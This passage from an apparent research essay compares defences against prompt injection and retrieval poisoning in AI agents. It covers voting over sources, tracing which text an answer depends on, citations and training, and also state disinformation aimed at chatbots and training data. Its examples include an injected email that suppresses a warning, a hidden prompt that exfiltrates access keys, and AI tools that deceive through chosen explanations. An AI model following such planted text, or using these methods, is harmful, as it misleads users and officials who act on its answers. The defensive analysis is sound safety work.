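An inbox summary can go wrong in the same ways. It may include everything the user needs but end with an attacker's advertisement, or the model may accidentally omit a colleague's warning about a deadline. If an attacker's email makes the model omit the warning, the summary has both contamination and suppression. The user can't recover the missing warning from the summary, though they could skip an advertisement.

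Restricting an agent's reply to a list of *n* options limits contamination to log₂ *n* bits. But a correct reply also carries at most log₂ *n* bits, so an attacker who controls the choice can suppress all of that information. With ten suppliers equally likely to be the right choice, just 3.3 bits of contamination is enough to lose the right answer completely.

A narrow reply, such as one supplier's name, protects the manager from an attacker's sales talk because it has no room for the many claims that make chatbots persuasive. But it also contains no reasons, so the manager can't tell if the supplier was chosen for a bad reason.

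### Reading sources separately and counting votes

When a model reads ten pages together, one of them can affect how it interprets the other nine. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) prevents this by having the model read each passage, or small group of passages, in a separate run. The paper's system, RobustRAG, then combines the answers in a way that limits how much each can contribute.

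Suppose the manager wants to know whether a particular pump can handle hot water, and the assistant finds ten independent reviews of it. Read separately, seven support "no" and three support "yes". An attacker who takes over one of the seven changes the vote to 6–4, and the answer is still "no". Taking over two produces a 5–5 tie, and taking over three reverses the result. In general, a vote of *a* to *b* survives *m* corrupted sources if

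*a* − *b* > 2*m*.

Votes are harder to count when answers are free text, because "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" are the same answer in different words. One version of RobustRAG extracts keywords from each reply, keeps those that appear in enough replies, and has the model write a final answer from the keywords without seeing the passages again. Another version works one token at a time. Each run gives every candidate token a probability between 0 and 1, and the system adds these up across runs. In the simplest setting, *m* malicious passages can add at most *m* to any token's total, so they can't displace a token that leads by more than *m* among the honest passages.

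This makes it possible to prove that an answer stays correct whatever the attacker writes. On a set of short questions about the news, with the small model Mistral-7B and one malicious passage in ten, Xiang and colleagues could prove this for 38% of questions. RobustRAG answered 71% correctly when nobody was attacking, about the same as an ordinary system. Many of the answers in the 33-point gap may still stay correct under a real attack, even without a proof. In tests with attacks, at most 15% succeeded, compared with over 90% in some tests on the ordinary system.

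Scores fell more on longer answers. Keywords and token totals preserve a name or a date much better than an explanation. On a task of writing short biographies with Mistral-7B, the ordinary system scored 78.4 out of 100, and the versions of RobustRAG scored between 63.4 and 71.2.

In *ReliabilityRAG*, Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025) try to keep more of the text. The model first answers the question from each document separately, and a smaller model then checks every pair of answers for contradictions. The software looks for the largest set of documents whose answers do not contradict one another. If several sets tie, it picks the one whose documents the search engine ranked higher. The main model then reads the chosen documents in full and writes the answer.

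If the contradiction checker never made a mistake, this would exclude the malicious documents whenever they were a minority. Shen and colleagues prove that if the checker's error rate is limited and the attacker controls at most a fifth of the documents, the chance of letting a malicious one through shrinks rapidly as the number of documents grows. They report better resistance than earlier methods, including on long answers. Their checker was right about 91% of the time on ordinary sentence pairs but only 70% on deliberately difficult ones, which are the kind an attacker would supply.

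*PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) avoids the many separate runs. It converts each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text's meaning, and compares many small groups of texts. It finds a group that is close to more than half of the others and gives the model a weighted average of that group's embeddings. On one set of search questions, the model answered 71% correctly and only 1% of attacks succeeded.

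Tan and colleagues say that 20% of the retrieved texts in that test are poisoned, but at the default settings this means one of eight texts. Their guarantee requires more than half of the possible groups to be free of poisoned texts. Eight texts make 56 groups of three. With one poisoned text, 35 groups are clean, but with two, only 20 are, so the guarantee no longer applies. The guarantee also limits how far the average embedding can move, which doesn't ensure that the answer stays correct, because two texts that differ only in a price may have almost the same embedding. Tan and colleagues aim the method mainly at false facts rather than injected instructions.

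### When votes mislead

All these methods assume that the attacker controls only a few sources. Xiang and colleagues point out that an accurate answer requires the useful honest passages to outnumber the malicious ones, and that even a person could not do better from the passages alone. RobustRAG offers no guarantee when five of ten passages are malicious. Far fewer can be enough to mislead it, because some pages are irrelevant to the question. If only two of the ten reviews mention hot water, two false reviews can tie the vote.

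The sources also have to be independent. Suppose each of ten pages has a 5% chance of being wrong. If their errors are unrelated, the chance that at least five are wrong is about 1 in 16,000. If all ten copied the same press release, the chance of a unanimous wrong vote is 1 in 20. An attacker can create such copies by publishing the same claim on several websites. Shen and colleagues and Xiang and colleagues both rely on search engines to make it hard to get many malicious pages into the top results. This is reasonable for popular questions but less so for questions about an obscure pump.

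A vote can also remove accurate information. If one reviewer has tested the pump in hot water and found that its seals wear quickly, while nine have tested it only in cold water and call it reliable, the best-informed review is in the minority. ReliabilityRAG might drop it for contradicting the others, even with no attacker involved.

A vote does not suit the original purchasing task, because each of the ten suppliers describes its own pump rather than answering a shared question, and each would vote for itself. Separate reading is still useful when combined with a form. A quarantined model could read each page alone and fill in the price, delivery time, warranty length and maximum water temperature. Ordinary code could then rank the pumps using weights the manager chose beforehand.

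The attacker could then change only their own row of the table. They could not criticise a rival, add a certificate to the criteria or address whoever does the ranking, but they could still list a £900 pump at £700. The manager would also miss anything important that the form has no box for, such as a note on an honest supplier's page that the pump needs a special power supply.

### Finding the text that made a difference

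Many of the pages an agent reads have no effect on its answer. If an agent's designer knew which pages these were, the answer would not need to carry their untrusted labels. Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024), in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, look for cases where the trusted documents would have been enough:

1. The model answers the question using all the documents.
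2. The software measures how likely the model would have been to write the same answer from the trusted documents alone.
3. If the answer would have been nearly as likely, the model answers again with only the trusted documents in its context.
4. The user receives this new answer with a "trusted" label. If the check in step 2 fails, the original answer keeps its "untrusted" label.

To make "nearly as likely" precise, write *D* for all the documents, *D*ₜ for the trusted ones, *q* for the request and *y* for the first answer. The check passes if

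*S*(*y* | *q*, *D*) − *S*(*y* | *q*, *D*ₜ) ≤ *λ*.

The score *S* is higher when the model finds the answer less surprising, and *λ* is the loss that the designer will tolerate.

In one example, a user asks how many people live in New York City. A trusted source gives about 8.4 million and an untrusted one gives around 8 million. The assistant can answer from the trusted source alone.

The guarantee comes from running the model again. An attacker might fool the check in step 2, but the new answer still comes from a run that never contained the attacker's text. A mistake in the check can therefore make the answer worse, but its "trusted" label remains true. Running the model again can also restore information an attacker made it omit. For example, if an outsider's email caused the assistant to drop a colleague's warning, and the software decides that the trusted emails are enough, the model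 writes the second summary without the outsider's email and can include the warning again.

But the attacker can affect whether there is a second answer. If a page pulls the first answer far from anything the trusted documents support, the check fails and the user gets the attacker's answer. That answer is correctly labeled "untrusted", but the label doesn't leave the user any better informed.

Siddiqui and colleagues tested the method with Llama-2, a family of open models from 2023. On invented personal records, with 14 documents and about 16,000 possible combinations per question, it identified exactly the right sets of documents for about 86% of questions. On news articles, which were harder, the smaller model relaxed the label in 57% of the cases where this was possible, but about 23% of those relaxations wrongly dropped a label that the answer needed. The method needs little extra computing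 with only two labels, trusted and untrusted, but if every document has its own label, the number of runs can grow exponentially with the number of documents.

Another example from their tests shows why removing untrusted text may remove the answer. A genuine article reports that Apple is introducing a red iPhone, and a fake one announces five fruit-inspired colours. The genuine article is enough to answer a question about the red iPhone, but only the fake one has an answer for someone who asks what the five colours are, so removing it leaves the model without an answer.

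That is the right result in this case, but the method would also remove the pump suppliers' real prices, since they too appear only on untrusted pages. Tracing can find the text that an answer depends on, but it can't determine whether the answer should depend on that text.

More recent work tries to replace the yes/no label with a measurement. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (May 2026) describes tracking labels through a language model as an open problem and suggests "fuzzy" labels that estimate how much information an output carries about each input. *GIF* (June 2026) proposes one such estimate. It slightly changes the model's internal representation of each piece of input and measures how much the probabilities of different outputs shift. The larger the shift, the more influence that piece has, and a large shift could trigger a closer check.

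This would let an assistant tell the manager that its recommendation depended heavily on one supplier's page. However, a measurement based on small changes only covers text similar to what the model read, and a very different page might have had a much larger effect.

Methods that test one page at a time can also miss an attacker who repeats a claim. If two pages contain the same false test result, removing either one leaves the answer unchanged, so neither appears to have influenced it. Siddiqui and colleagues avoid this problem by removing all the untrusted documents together.

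### Showing where a claim came from

An assistant could keep the supplier's claim in its answer and attribute it to the supplier. "The maker says this pump runs for 20,000 hours between services" gives the manager more information than the same claim without "the maker says". For the attribution to be reliable, the software around the model has to keep the record of sources, because an attacker may be able to influence anything the model writes about its sources.

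Zhang (2026), in *Agent libOS*, describes software that does this for long-running agents. It attaches labels and fixed source references to data, and the model can't change them. A person can approve sending sensitive information to a particular recipient, but this approval doesn't make untrusted information trusted. This would prevent one problem with approval screens, where a click meant to allow one step also makes the data behind it look reliable. Zhang does not claim that the system stops untrusted text from changing an agent's plan.

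Such a record shows which sources were in the context but not which of them led to a given sentence. Labels for smaller pieces of text would help. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests labelling text by the website it came from and giving more trust to signed documentation from a known maintainer. A signature is more useful on this documentation than on a supplier's sales page, because a maintainer has authority over how the software works and usually has no reason to mislead its users.

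Verbatim quotation is easier to guarantee. If the assistant puts a claim in quotation marks, ordinary code can search for those exact words in a saved copy of the page the assistant read, and reject the answer if they aren't there. This check makes the answer somewhat less fluent, and it rules out invented and altered quotations but not selective ones. For example, an assistant could accurately quote "The pump is reliable" from the sentence "The pump is reliable in cold water, but its seals wear quickly above 60 °C".

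Citations are more flexible because the assistant can use its own words and cite the page that supports them. But the model usually chooses the citation, and it may choose the wrong one. Siddiqui and colleagues asked Llama-2 which documents its answer needed, as a comparison for their own tracing method. The smaller version identified exactly the right sets for 1.6% of questions and the larger one for 12.7%, compared with about 86% for tracing. The test was strict because several combinations of documents could support an answer, and the model had to find all the minimal ones. Llama-2 is also more than three years old, so these figures are a poor guide to how accurately a current assistant cites a web page.

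A company can measure the accuracy of its assistant's citations by checking a random sample. If 95 out of 100 citations support the claims attached to them, the true rate is probably between 89% and 98%. The checker should read the saved page rather than ask the assistant whether the citation is right.

Even perfect citations wouldn't solve the main problem, because an assistant can correctly cite an attacker's page and still repeat its false price. A citation lets the manager discount the claim, but only if the manager notices the citation and cares where the claim came from. By comparison, most shoppers who saw "Sponsored" labels still chose a sponsored book.

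Checking the claim against a second source goes further, because it can show that the claim is false. Suppose a testing laboratory has data on 60% of the suppliers' technical claims, and comparing the two catches 90% of the false claims it covers. The check then catches

0.6 × 0.9 = 54%

of false claims, if false claims are as likely as true ones to be covered. An attacker who knows what the laboratory tests will lie about something else, and the percentage will fall. As with evidence for an approver, the supplier's page must not affect which source the software uses.

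The check takes extra searches and time, and someone has to decide what happens to claims it can't confirm. Leaving them out would remove many correct prices. The assistant could instead list them separately as the supplier's own statements, so the manager knows which ones to ask about before ordering.

### Training a model to give manipulation less weight

Developers also train models to resist malicious text, whereas the other methods leave the model unchanged and restrict what goes in or comes out. Most of this training concerns injected commands. Jacob and colleagues describe two such methods, StruQ and SecAlign, from 2024 and 2025, which use examples of injections to teach a model to continue with the user's task. The user loses no information, and nobody has to design a form. But researchers have since found attacks that get past such training, even when the attacker can see only the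 model's outputs.

Recent models have become much better at ignoring commands, but the peer-review experiments suggest that slanted wording still sways them. Training a model to recognise commands in the wrong place does little to address slanted wording in an abstract that contains no commands.

A developer could train against slanted wording more directly. The training data would contain pairs of pages with the same facts, one written plainly and one in urgent or flattering language, and the developer would penalise the model whenever it ranked the two differently. This uses the definition of judgment integrity as a training goal. It should reduce the effect of tone, because a program can produce many such pairs and it is clear that both pages in a pair should rank the same.

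It would not provide a guarantee, because training and testing cover a limited number of texts and the attacker can write others. Suppose a developer tries 1,000 manipulative pages on the trained model and none works. Statistically, the true success rate for pages of that kind is then probably below 0.3%. An attacker with access to the same model can write 1,000 new versions and keep the best one. If each had an independent 0.3% chance of working, the chance that at least one works would be

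1 − 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 95%.

The attacker can also write a kind of page that the developer never tried, and then the 0.3% does not apply at all.

Training can also make a model too suspicious. A model that has learned to distrust enthusiastic claims may underrate an honest supplier whose page is enthusiastic because its pump is much better. Training also can't enable a model to detect a plausible false price from the page alone.

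### Which routes each method limits

Untrusted content can influence an agent as evidence, as an instruction, through framing and selection, or by redefining the task. The table shows how much each method limits these kinds of influence.

| Method | Evidence | Instructions | Framing and selection | Redefining the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow replies | No; a false fact can still decide the reply | Stops new commands from reaching the planner, but one can still corrupt the reply | Removes the wording, but it may already have affected the reply | Yes, if the questions are fixed beforehand |
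| A separate form for each source | Limits a lie to the source's own row | Limits a command to the source's own row | Stops one page from colouring another; omissions remain | Yes, if the form and weights are fixed beforehand |
| Separate reading and voting | Yes, if enough useful, independent sources are honest | Yes, on the same condition | Partly; the vote may discard an accurate minority | Yes, if the question is fixed beforehand |
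| Answering again without untrusted text | Yes, if trusted sources are enough | Yes, if trusted sources are enough | Yes, for slant in the removed text | Yes, if trusted sources are enough |
| Quotations and citations | No, but they show whose claim it is | No | No; a quotation can be selective | No |
| Checking a second source | Yes, for claims that the source covers | No | Only where it supplies the missing fact | No |
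| Training | No, if the false claim looks ordinary | Often, without a guarantee | Possibly, for wording similar to the training examples | Possibly, without a guarantee |

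## When guarding actions is enough and when it is not

None of these methods stops every plausible lie, so a designer has to decide how much influence on the answer to tolerate. Guarding only the agent's actions is reasonable for some tasks, but in others a wrong answer can do as much damage as a wrong payment.

### The case for guarding only actions

OpenAI wants to design agents so that "the impact of manipulation is constrained, even if it succeeds". The attackers it sees on ChatGPT most often try to make the assistant send secret information from a conversation to a third party, and a gate can stop the assistant from sending it. OpenAI also trains its models to resist manipulation, and it does not claim that limiting actions makes answers reliable. But it does not list advising the user as a dangerous capability.

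Someone who thinks such limits are enough can point out that people have always read slanted material, such as advertisements, partisan newspapers, and web pages whose owners pay specialists to raise their search rankings. Readers compare sources and discount obvious interests, and they can treat an AI's answer the same way. The user also still makes the decision. And gates deal with the harms that are fastest and hardest to undo, such as the theft of a file, while a manager who bought the second-best pump can buy a different one next time.

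Overreacting also has drawbacks. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025), a study of chatbots and Russian disinformation, warns that alarm about disinformation can lower trust in reliable media and increase support for repressive policies. A developer who removed every slanted page from an assistant's sources would also be deciding what its users may learn about.

### The case against

The opposing view is that an answer itself influences the person who reads it. Bruce Schneier's post *We Are Still Unable to Secure LLMs from Malicious Inputs* (August 2025) describes a hidden prompt that made ChatGPT search a user's files for access keys and send them to an outside server. Matthias Urlichs, commenting on the post, thought such attacks were fairly easy to block and worried more about a hidden instruction to "not report a proposal's obvious inconsistencies". An official who asked for a summary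 of that proposal would get one that left the inconsistencies out, and nothing about the exchange would trigger a gate.

The comparison with newspapers and search engines also leaves out the clues people use to discount a source. A newspaper's readers know which newspaper they are reading, and a search page shows several links with their addresses. People who stop at an AI summary lose those clues. The Global Disinformation Index, a group that rates news sites for disinformation, reports in *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) that 60% of searches end without a click. Its conclusion that whoever owns the summary controls the narrative goes too far, since people often ignore AI advice.

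The problem is worse because a few models answer questions for very large numbers of people, so text that influences one of them can affect everyone who asks it about the same subject. People also check a system less as they get used to it. The professional testers, for example, approved more dangerous commands late in a session.

The two sides are mostly talking about different losses. Limits on actions work well against theft and unauthorised payments, and the critics don't deny this. They are concerned about decisions that people make themselves, based on bad advice. Which loss is larger depends on the task.

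### An older dispute about AI that only gives advice

Researchers argued about a similar question long before language models could use tools. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), Holden Karnofsky, who then helped to run the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised a charity that studied the dangers of superhuman AI. He thought the institute had neglected a safer design called "tool AI". His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one, but lets the driver decide whether to take it.

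In Karnofsky's account, a tool and an agent both begin by calculating which action would maximise some parameter, based on an existing data set. The tool then summarises the calculation for its user, while the agent carries out the action. Since a tool has no motivations, Karnofsky saw "no reason to expect intentional trickery or manipulation" in how it displayed its results.

One objection was that a tool might have to do something dangerous to collect its data, *D*. Karnofsky answered that the tool could treat *D* as fixed, or use a few safe operations such as Google queries, and suggest any further data collection to its user. His answer addresses the risk of gathering data but not the risk that somebody has tampered with the data.

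Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute answered in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* that the design only sounded simple. To explain a plan well, software has to model its user, predict what the user would believe after each possible explanation, and choose an explanation on that basis. Yudkowsky wrote that "Just make suggestions—don't do anything!" was "just more English". People also can't check some answers, such as a chess computer's reason for a move, which is a tree of billions of positions. Asking for plans that people can understand doesn't solve this, because a system could then choose whatever explanation produced the reaction it was aiming for.

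Yudkowsky tried to work out exactly what is gained when a person approves an AI's suggestion, and admitted he had not got far. Part of the answer, from the data-processing inequality, is that approval adds only what the approver knows from sources other than the suggestion.

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the writer Gwern Branwen argued that tool AI would not last, because people slow it down. If a person accounts for half the time a decision takes, speeding up everything else can at most double the overall speed, so competitors have a reason to remove the person. Until then, users will check a tool's answers less as they trust it more. Branwen also cites Stuart Armstrong's point that a summary may leave out a plan's main drawback or describe the plan in the most attractive way. Advice also changes the world when many people follow it. Critics in Los Angeles, for example, accuse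 navigation apps of making traffic worse by sending drivers down the same shortcuts.

### Which arguments apply to an outside attacker

Karnofsky, Yudkowsky and Branwen were mainly concerned with what an AI system might do in pursuit of its own aims. Karnofsky's main reassurance fails when the influence comes from an outsider. The tool may have no motive to deceive, but the pump supplier does, and the supplier wrote part of *D*. The tool correctly calculates the best *A* for that data and reports it accurately, so the manager gets the supplier's pump. Giving the model better aims would not help, because a model with good aims can still rely on a false price.

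A tool still has other advantages. A driver who dislikes a route can change a setting to see another. Similarly, the manager can ask for the ranking again without delivery time, or without one supplier's test results, to see how much the ranking depended on them.

Yudkowsky's point about answers that people can't check applies in full, because the reason an answer is wrong makes no difference to the reader. The worry about explanations chosen for their effect also applies, except that the attacker chooses them, as when researchers tuned abstracts to please an AI reviewer. But a deceptive AI system would be a more capable opponent than most outside attackers, because it could respond to the reader's doubts, while they have to write the page in advance.

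Branwen's points about checking, omissions and mass use apply without change. If companies remove the person, as predicted, and let the purchasing assistant place orders itself, its recommendation becomes a tool call, and a label check can detect that the order depends on untrusted pages. The company then has to block such orders or openly accept purchases based on suppliers' claims. When a manager approves the orders, they still depend on those pages, but the approval hides this from the payment system.

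### Five conditions that decide a case

Suppose *N* people ask for advice on the same matter. An attacker's text corrupts each answer with probability *p*, somebody catches a corrupted answer before it does harm with probability *k*, and each one that nobody catches causes a loss *L* that remains after any repairs. The expected loss is

*N* × *p* × (1 − *k*) × *L*.

Reversibility matters first, because *L* is small if people can easily undo the decision. The reader's independent knowledge and the time available for checking both increase *k*. *N* is the number of people who get the same advice, and a large *N* also gives an attacker more reason to attack. If another agent uses the output, an error can spread before a person sees it.

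Guarding actions may be enough for an individual user but not for the company that runs the assistant. Suppose a bad product recommendation costs a shopper £20, attackers corrupt 1% of recommendations, and shoppers catch half of those. Each shopper loses 10p on average, which is not worth much trouble to prevent. If a million people use the assistant, their losses total £100,000, and the company could reasonably spend money on better protection.

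### A shopping list, a medical summary, a code change and a briefing

For a weekly shopping list, guarding payments is usually enough. The shopper knows roughly what bread costs, can delete an item before paying and will shop again next week. A spending cap prevents any large loss. Some harm could still go unnoticed, such as a slightly less healthy basket every week for a year. Guarding payments is also not enough for a shopper with a nut allergy, who may trust a false "nut-free" claim and be harmed before they can correct the mistake.

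A medical summary needs more protection. Suppose an assistant summarises a patient's file, including letters from other clinics and documents the patient supplied, for a doctor who has only ten minutes. A gate can stop the assistant from issuing a prescription, but the doctor will write one after reading the summary. Medical training helps doctors somewhat in spotting a strange diagnosis, though those in the Pakistani trial still did worse with wrong suggestions. It helps less with omissions, because a doctor can't know from training that a new patient is allergic to penicillin. Few people have a motive to tamper with such a file, but a patient who wants a particular drug might. Some of the worst errors would be easy to prevent by having ordinary code copy allergies, current medicines and test results straight from the clinic's own records and show them beside the summary.

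A code change is easy to reverse before release. If a coding agent has followed poisoned documentation and added a line that leaks passwords, a programmer can delete the line. Reviewers know the program and often have days to look at it. After release, the same line may run on a million computers, and other agents may copy it into other programs. Unlike in a recommendation, the attacker's influence in code eventually has to show up as something the program does, so a gate can check for it. For example, engineers can run the new version in isolation with fake passwords and watch for unexpected connections. Guarding actions can therefore prevent much of the harm here, provided the gate covers the release and the reviewers don't rely on the agent's own description of the change. A test can still miss a leak that only starts under conditions nobody tried.

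A briefing for a military or emergency decision does badly on every condition. Suppose a river is rising, and an emergency manager asks an assistant to summarise reports about a levee. An attacker has posted several reports claiming that engineers inspected the levee that morning and found it sound. The assistant can't set off the sirens or order buses without approval, and it doesn't ask to. The manager reads in the summary that the levee is sound and decides not to evacuate. The gate works as designed, but it can only stop the assistant's actions, and the harm here comes from the manager not evacuating.

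A military officer deciding whether an approaching aircraft is hostile may have only minutes. A rule that no weapon fires without the officer's order leaves the decision with the person who read the briefing. In both cases, gates on actions are necessary but not enough. The system's designers should also keep material from the open web in a separate part of the briefing, with its sources, and require a reading from something the attacker can't write to, such as a water gauge or a radar.

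### One text and many readers

The formula for expected loss treats a thousand small errors and one enormous error as equal if they cost the same on average. They can differ greatly in practice. Suppose 1,000 people each have a 1% chance of getting a corrupted answer. On average, ten of them get one. How far the number strays from ten depends on *ρ*, the correlation between any two people's errors. Its standard deviation is

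√(*N* *p* (1 − *p*) [1 + (*N* − 1) *ρ*]).

When 1,000 people each have a 1% chance of getting a corrupted answer, the standard deviation of the number of corrupted answers depends on how correlated the errors are. If the errors are independent, it is about 3, so nearly every such group has fewer than 20 corrupted answers. With a correlation of 0.1, it is about 32. With a correlation of 1, it is about 99, and there is a 99% chance that nobody gets a corrupted answer and a 1% chance that all 1,000 people do.

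A company can absorb ten bad purchases more easily than it can replace every pump it owns. A shared error is also harder to notice. People normally catch a wrong answer by comparing it with a colleague's, but that doesn't work if the colleague asked the same model and the model read the same page.

People who use the same model can still get different errors. GDI asked Mistral Large eight times whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian town of Volnoye, which GDI says had not happened. The wording changed every time. Some answers presented the capture as fact, some attributed the claim to the Russian defence ministry, and some reported no evidence for it. Other chatbots have been more consistent. In the 2025 study of Russian disinformation, repeated answers from ChatGPT-4o, Copilot and Grok-2 differed only 3–4% of the time in whether they supported a false claim, compared with 17% for Gemini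 2.5 Flash.

Franklin and colleagues describe how an attacker might exploit such correlation. In a congestion trap, a planted signal makes many similar agents go after the same limited resource at once. For example, a false report of a fuel shortage could lead thousands of assistants to advise their users to fill up that afternoon, which could cause a real shortage. In a cascade, the agents' reactions to a false signal set off further reactions by other agents. Franklin and colleagues regard these traps as more theoretical than hidden instructions, and expect them to matter more as agents carry out more economic activity.

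### From planted text to catastrophe

The most serious worry is that a hostile state could mislead officials into a disastrous decision through the text their AI systems read. Several things would have to go wrong in sequence for that to happen, and the table lists them with the kind of evidence that exists for each.

| Link | Status |
|---|---|
| A state puts text where AI models will find it | Observed |
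| Models repeat the text's claims to users | Tested, with very different results |
| Officials use such models in their work | Observed |
| Planted text changes a briefing on an urgent decision | Conjectured |
| The official follows the wrong briefing | Tested on doctors and members of the public; conjectured for military and emergency decisions |
| Other offices make the same mistake and fail to correct it | Conjectured |
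| Irreversible harm follows before anyone finds out | Conjectured |

All the links have to hold, so the whole sequence is less likely than any one of them. Its probability can't be calculated yet, because nobody has measured how often the conjectured links hold.

### What states have planted and how models respond

The best-known attempt is the Pravda network, a group of more than 190 pro-Russian websites that a French government agency exposed in February 2024. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) cites investigations that counted over 3.6 million articles from the network in 2024. According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), the sites mostly republish others' material, including that of Russian state media. The American Sunlight Project warned in February 2025 that the sites seemed to target chatbots rather than human readers. A month later, the company NewsGuard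 reported that chatbots had repeated the network's false claims in 33% of answers.

*LLMs grooming or data voids?* disputes that figure, partly because NewsGuard counted some answers in which the chatbot had flagged the claim as disinformation. In April 2025, its researchers asked four chatbots 13 questions, repeating them from Britain and Switzerland, and collected 416 answers. Of these, 5% supported a false claim and 8% cited a Pravda site. Almost all of the citations were in answers to narrow questions about details that mainstream news had not covered. The researchers concluded that these gaps in coverage, or "data voids", explained the results better than successful manipulation by Russia. The cause matters less to the reader than to someone assigning blame, and an attacker can create a data void by inventing an event.

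GDI tested this weakness directly in 2026 by asking only about topics that Kremlin-aligned sites promoted and mainstream outlets barely covered. Claude Sonnet 5 repeated a contested or false claim in 70% of 128 answers, and Mistral Large in 71%. Many of these answers included a warning or a rebuttal. Claude presented the claim as true in 28% of the answers that repeated it, or about a fifth of all its answers. Mistral did so in 48%, or about a third of all its answers. GDI also had Claude exclude 191 sites from its searches. This reduced the number of answers with those sites in their search results from 30 of 34 to one, but the number that agreed with the claim hardly changed (10 without the exclusion and 13 with it). The same claims may have been available on other sites.

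Demos, a think tank, asked five models about claims from one sanctioned Russian organisation. InternetUA reports in *Дослідження* (2026) that about one in six of 3,000 answers supported the claims, another 31% used them without mentioning their origin, and 52% rebutted them. In one case, Mistral's model confirmed a false story about Ukrainian officials mining cryptocurrency at state power stations.

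The largest study, *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026), analysed 18,263 answers from four AI assistants about Latvia's parliamentary election. The assistants cited sources that hostile states own or influence in 34.6% of answers in Russian, 9.8% in English and 4.0% in Latvian. But the answers were generally factual, and the rate didn't rise as the election approached. The Pravda network supplied only 1% of the citations to these sources. Most came from openly Russian state media and institutions, which the assistants rarely identified as such.

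These studies show that states publish material that models pick up, but that it has little effect on the answers to most questions. The Pravda network's millions of articles seem to have had little effect in the Latvian test. The risk is greater for obscure or very recent events, which few other sources cover, and officials often ask about such events in an emergency.

### Influence through training data

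States can also influence a model before any agent opens a page, because developers train models on text from the web. Waight, Yang and colleagues found in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (*Nature*, 2026) that 1.64% of the Chinese documents in one large training collection matched media that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. They also trained Llama-2-13b, an open model from 2023, on some of this material. After as few as 6,400 documents, nearly 80% of its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's.

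Commercial models showed a similar pattern. Human judges found answers about China's leaders and institutions more favourable in Chinese than in English in 75.3% of comparisons. Across 37 countries, models also tended to describe a government more favourably in its own language where the press was less free. That comparison alone can't establish the cause, because people who write in those languages may differ in other ways, but the training experiment makes state media a plausible one. Governments probably produced most of this material to influence their own citizens, but Waight and colleagues point out that its effect on AI gives governments another reason to control the media.

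Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, found that state media makes up only 0.2–0.6% of English web data used for training. Within that share, pages from government-controlled outlets rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. Much of the recent rise came from independent public broadcasters blocking the programs that collect training data, while controlled outlets mostly did not. State media's share is much larger in some languages, reaching 17.8% in Uyghur.

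Li, Haider and colleagues also let four older models search state media before answering questions about disputed territories. This moved the answers towards the claims of the country whose media the models read. When the models could read media from all the rival countries, their answers became more consistent across languages but agreed less with Wikipedia, which served as the reference.

Integrity labels don't protect against influence through training. A system such as FIDES labels the text that enters the model's context but not what the model learned earlier, so it treats any bias the planner learned in training as trusted. Developers can filter the training data instead. *TildeOpen LLM* describes removing Russian state propaganda from a model's training data, and its developers believe they were the first to do so.

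### Officials who use the same models

By July 2026, GenAI.mil, the US Defense Department's AI platform, had almost 1.7 million users (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*). It had offered Google's Gemini, and Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in September that the department was adding versions of ChatGPT and Grok (2026, *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*). Staff may use the military version of ChatGPT for sensitive but unclassified information (Oliverio, 2026, *The military’s ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon’s GenAI platform*). So up to three million people may soon depend on three companies' models.

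*Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports* (Hale, 2026) describes officials using the platform for documents that legislators receive. The military is also consolidating its data analysis. In *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026), the Pentagon's AI chief said the Maven Smart System had replaced "six, eight, ten" earlier systems.

This is good evidence of widespread use, but it doesn't show that anyone makes urgent decisions based on summaries of the open web. Commanders also have satellites, radar and reports from their own troops, which are harder for an outsider to falsify than a web page, though armies have long used decoys to do so. An attacker could more easily influence an emergency manager, who may have to rely on posts from the public in the first hours of a disaster.

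### From a wrong briefing to irreversible harm

Governments usually have several offices check an important claim, but this could protect them less if the offices tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose three offices each miss a false claim 30% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three miss it 0.3³ = 2.7% of the time. If all three read summaries by the same model of the same pages, they could all miss it as much as 30% of the time. Consolidation may still be worthwhile, since one good system can make fewer mistakes than eight poor ones, but a government that consolidates should keep at least one office working from different sources with different tools.

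Limits on actions can help at the final step, even when everyone has read the same false briefing. A compulsory delay before an irreversible step gives contrary evidence time to arrive, and requiring a confirming sensor reading can stop an attack that relies only on false documents. These limits protect against being tricked into acting, but they would not have helped the emergency manager, because the attacker only had to keep the manager waiting until the levee failed.
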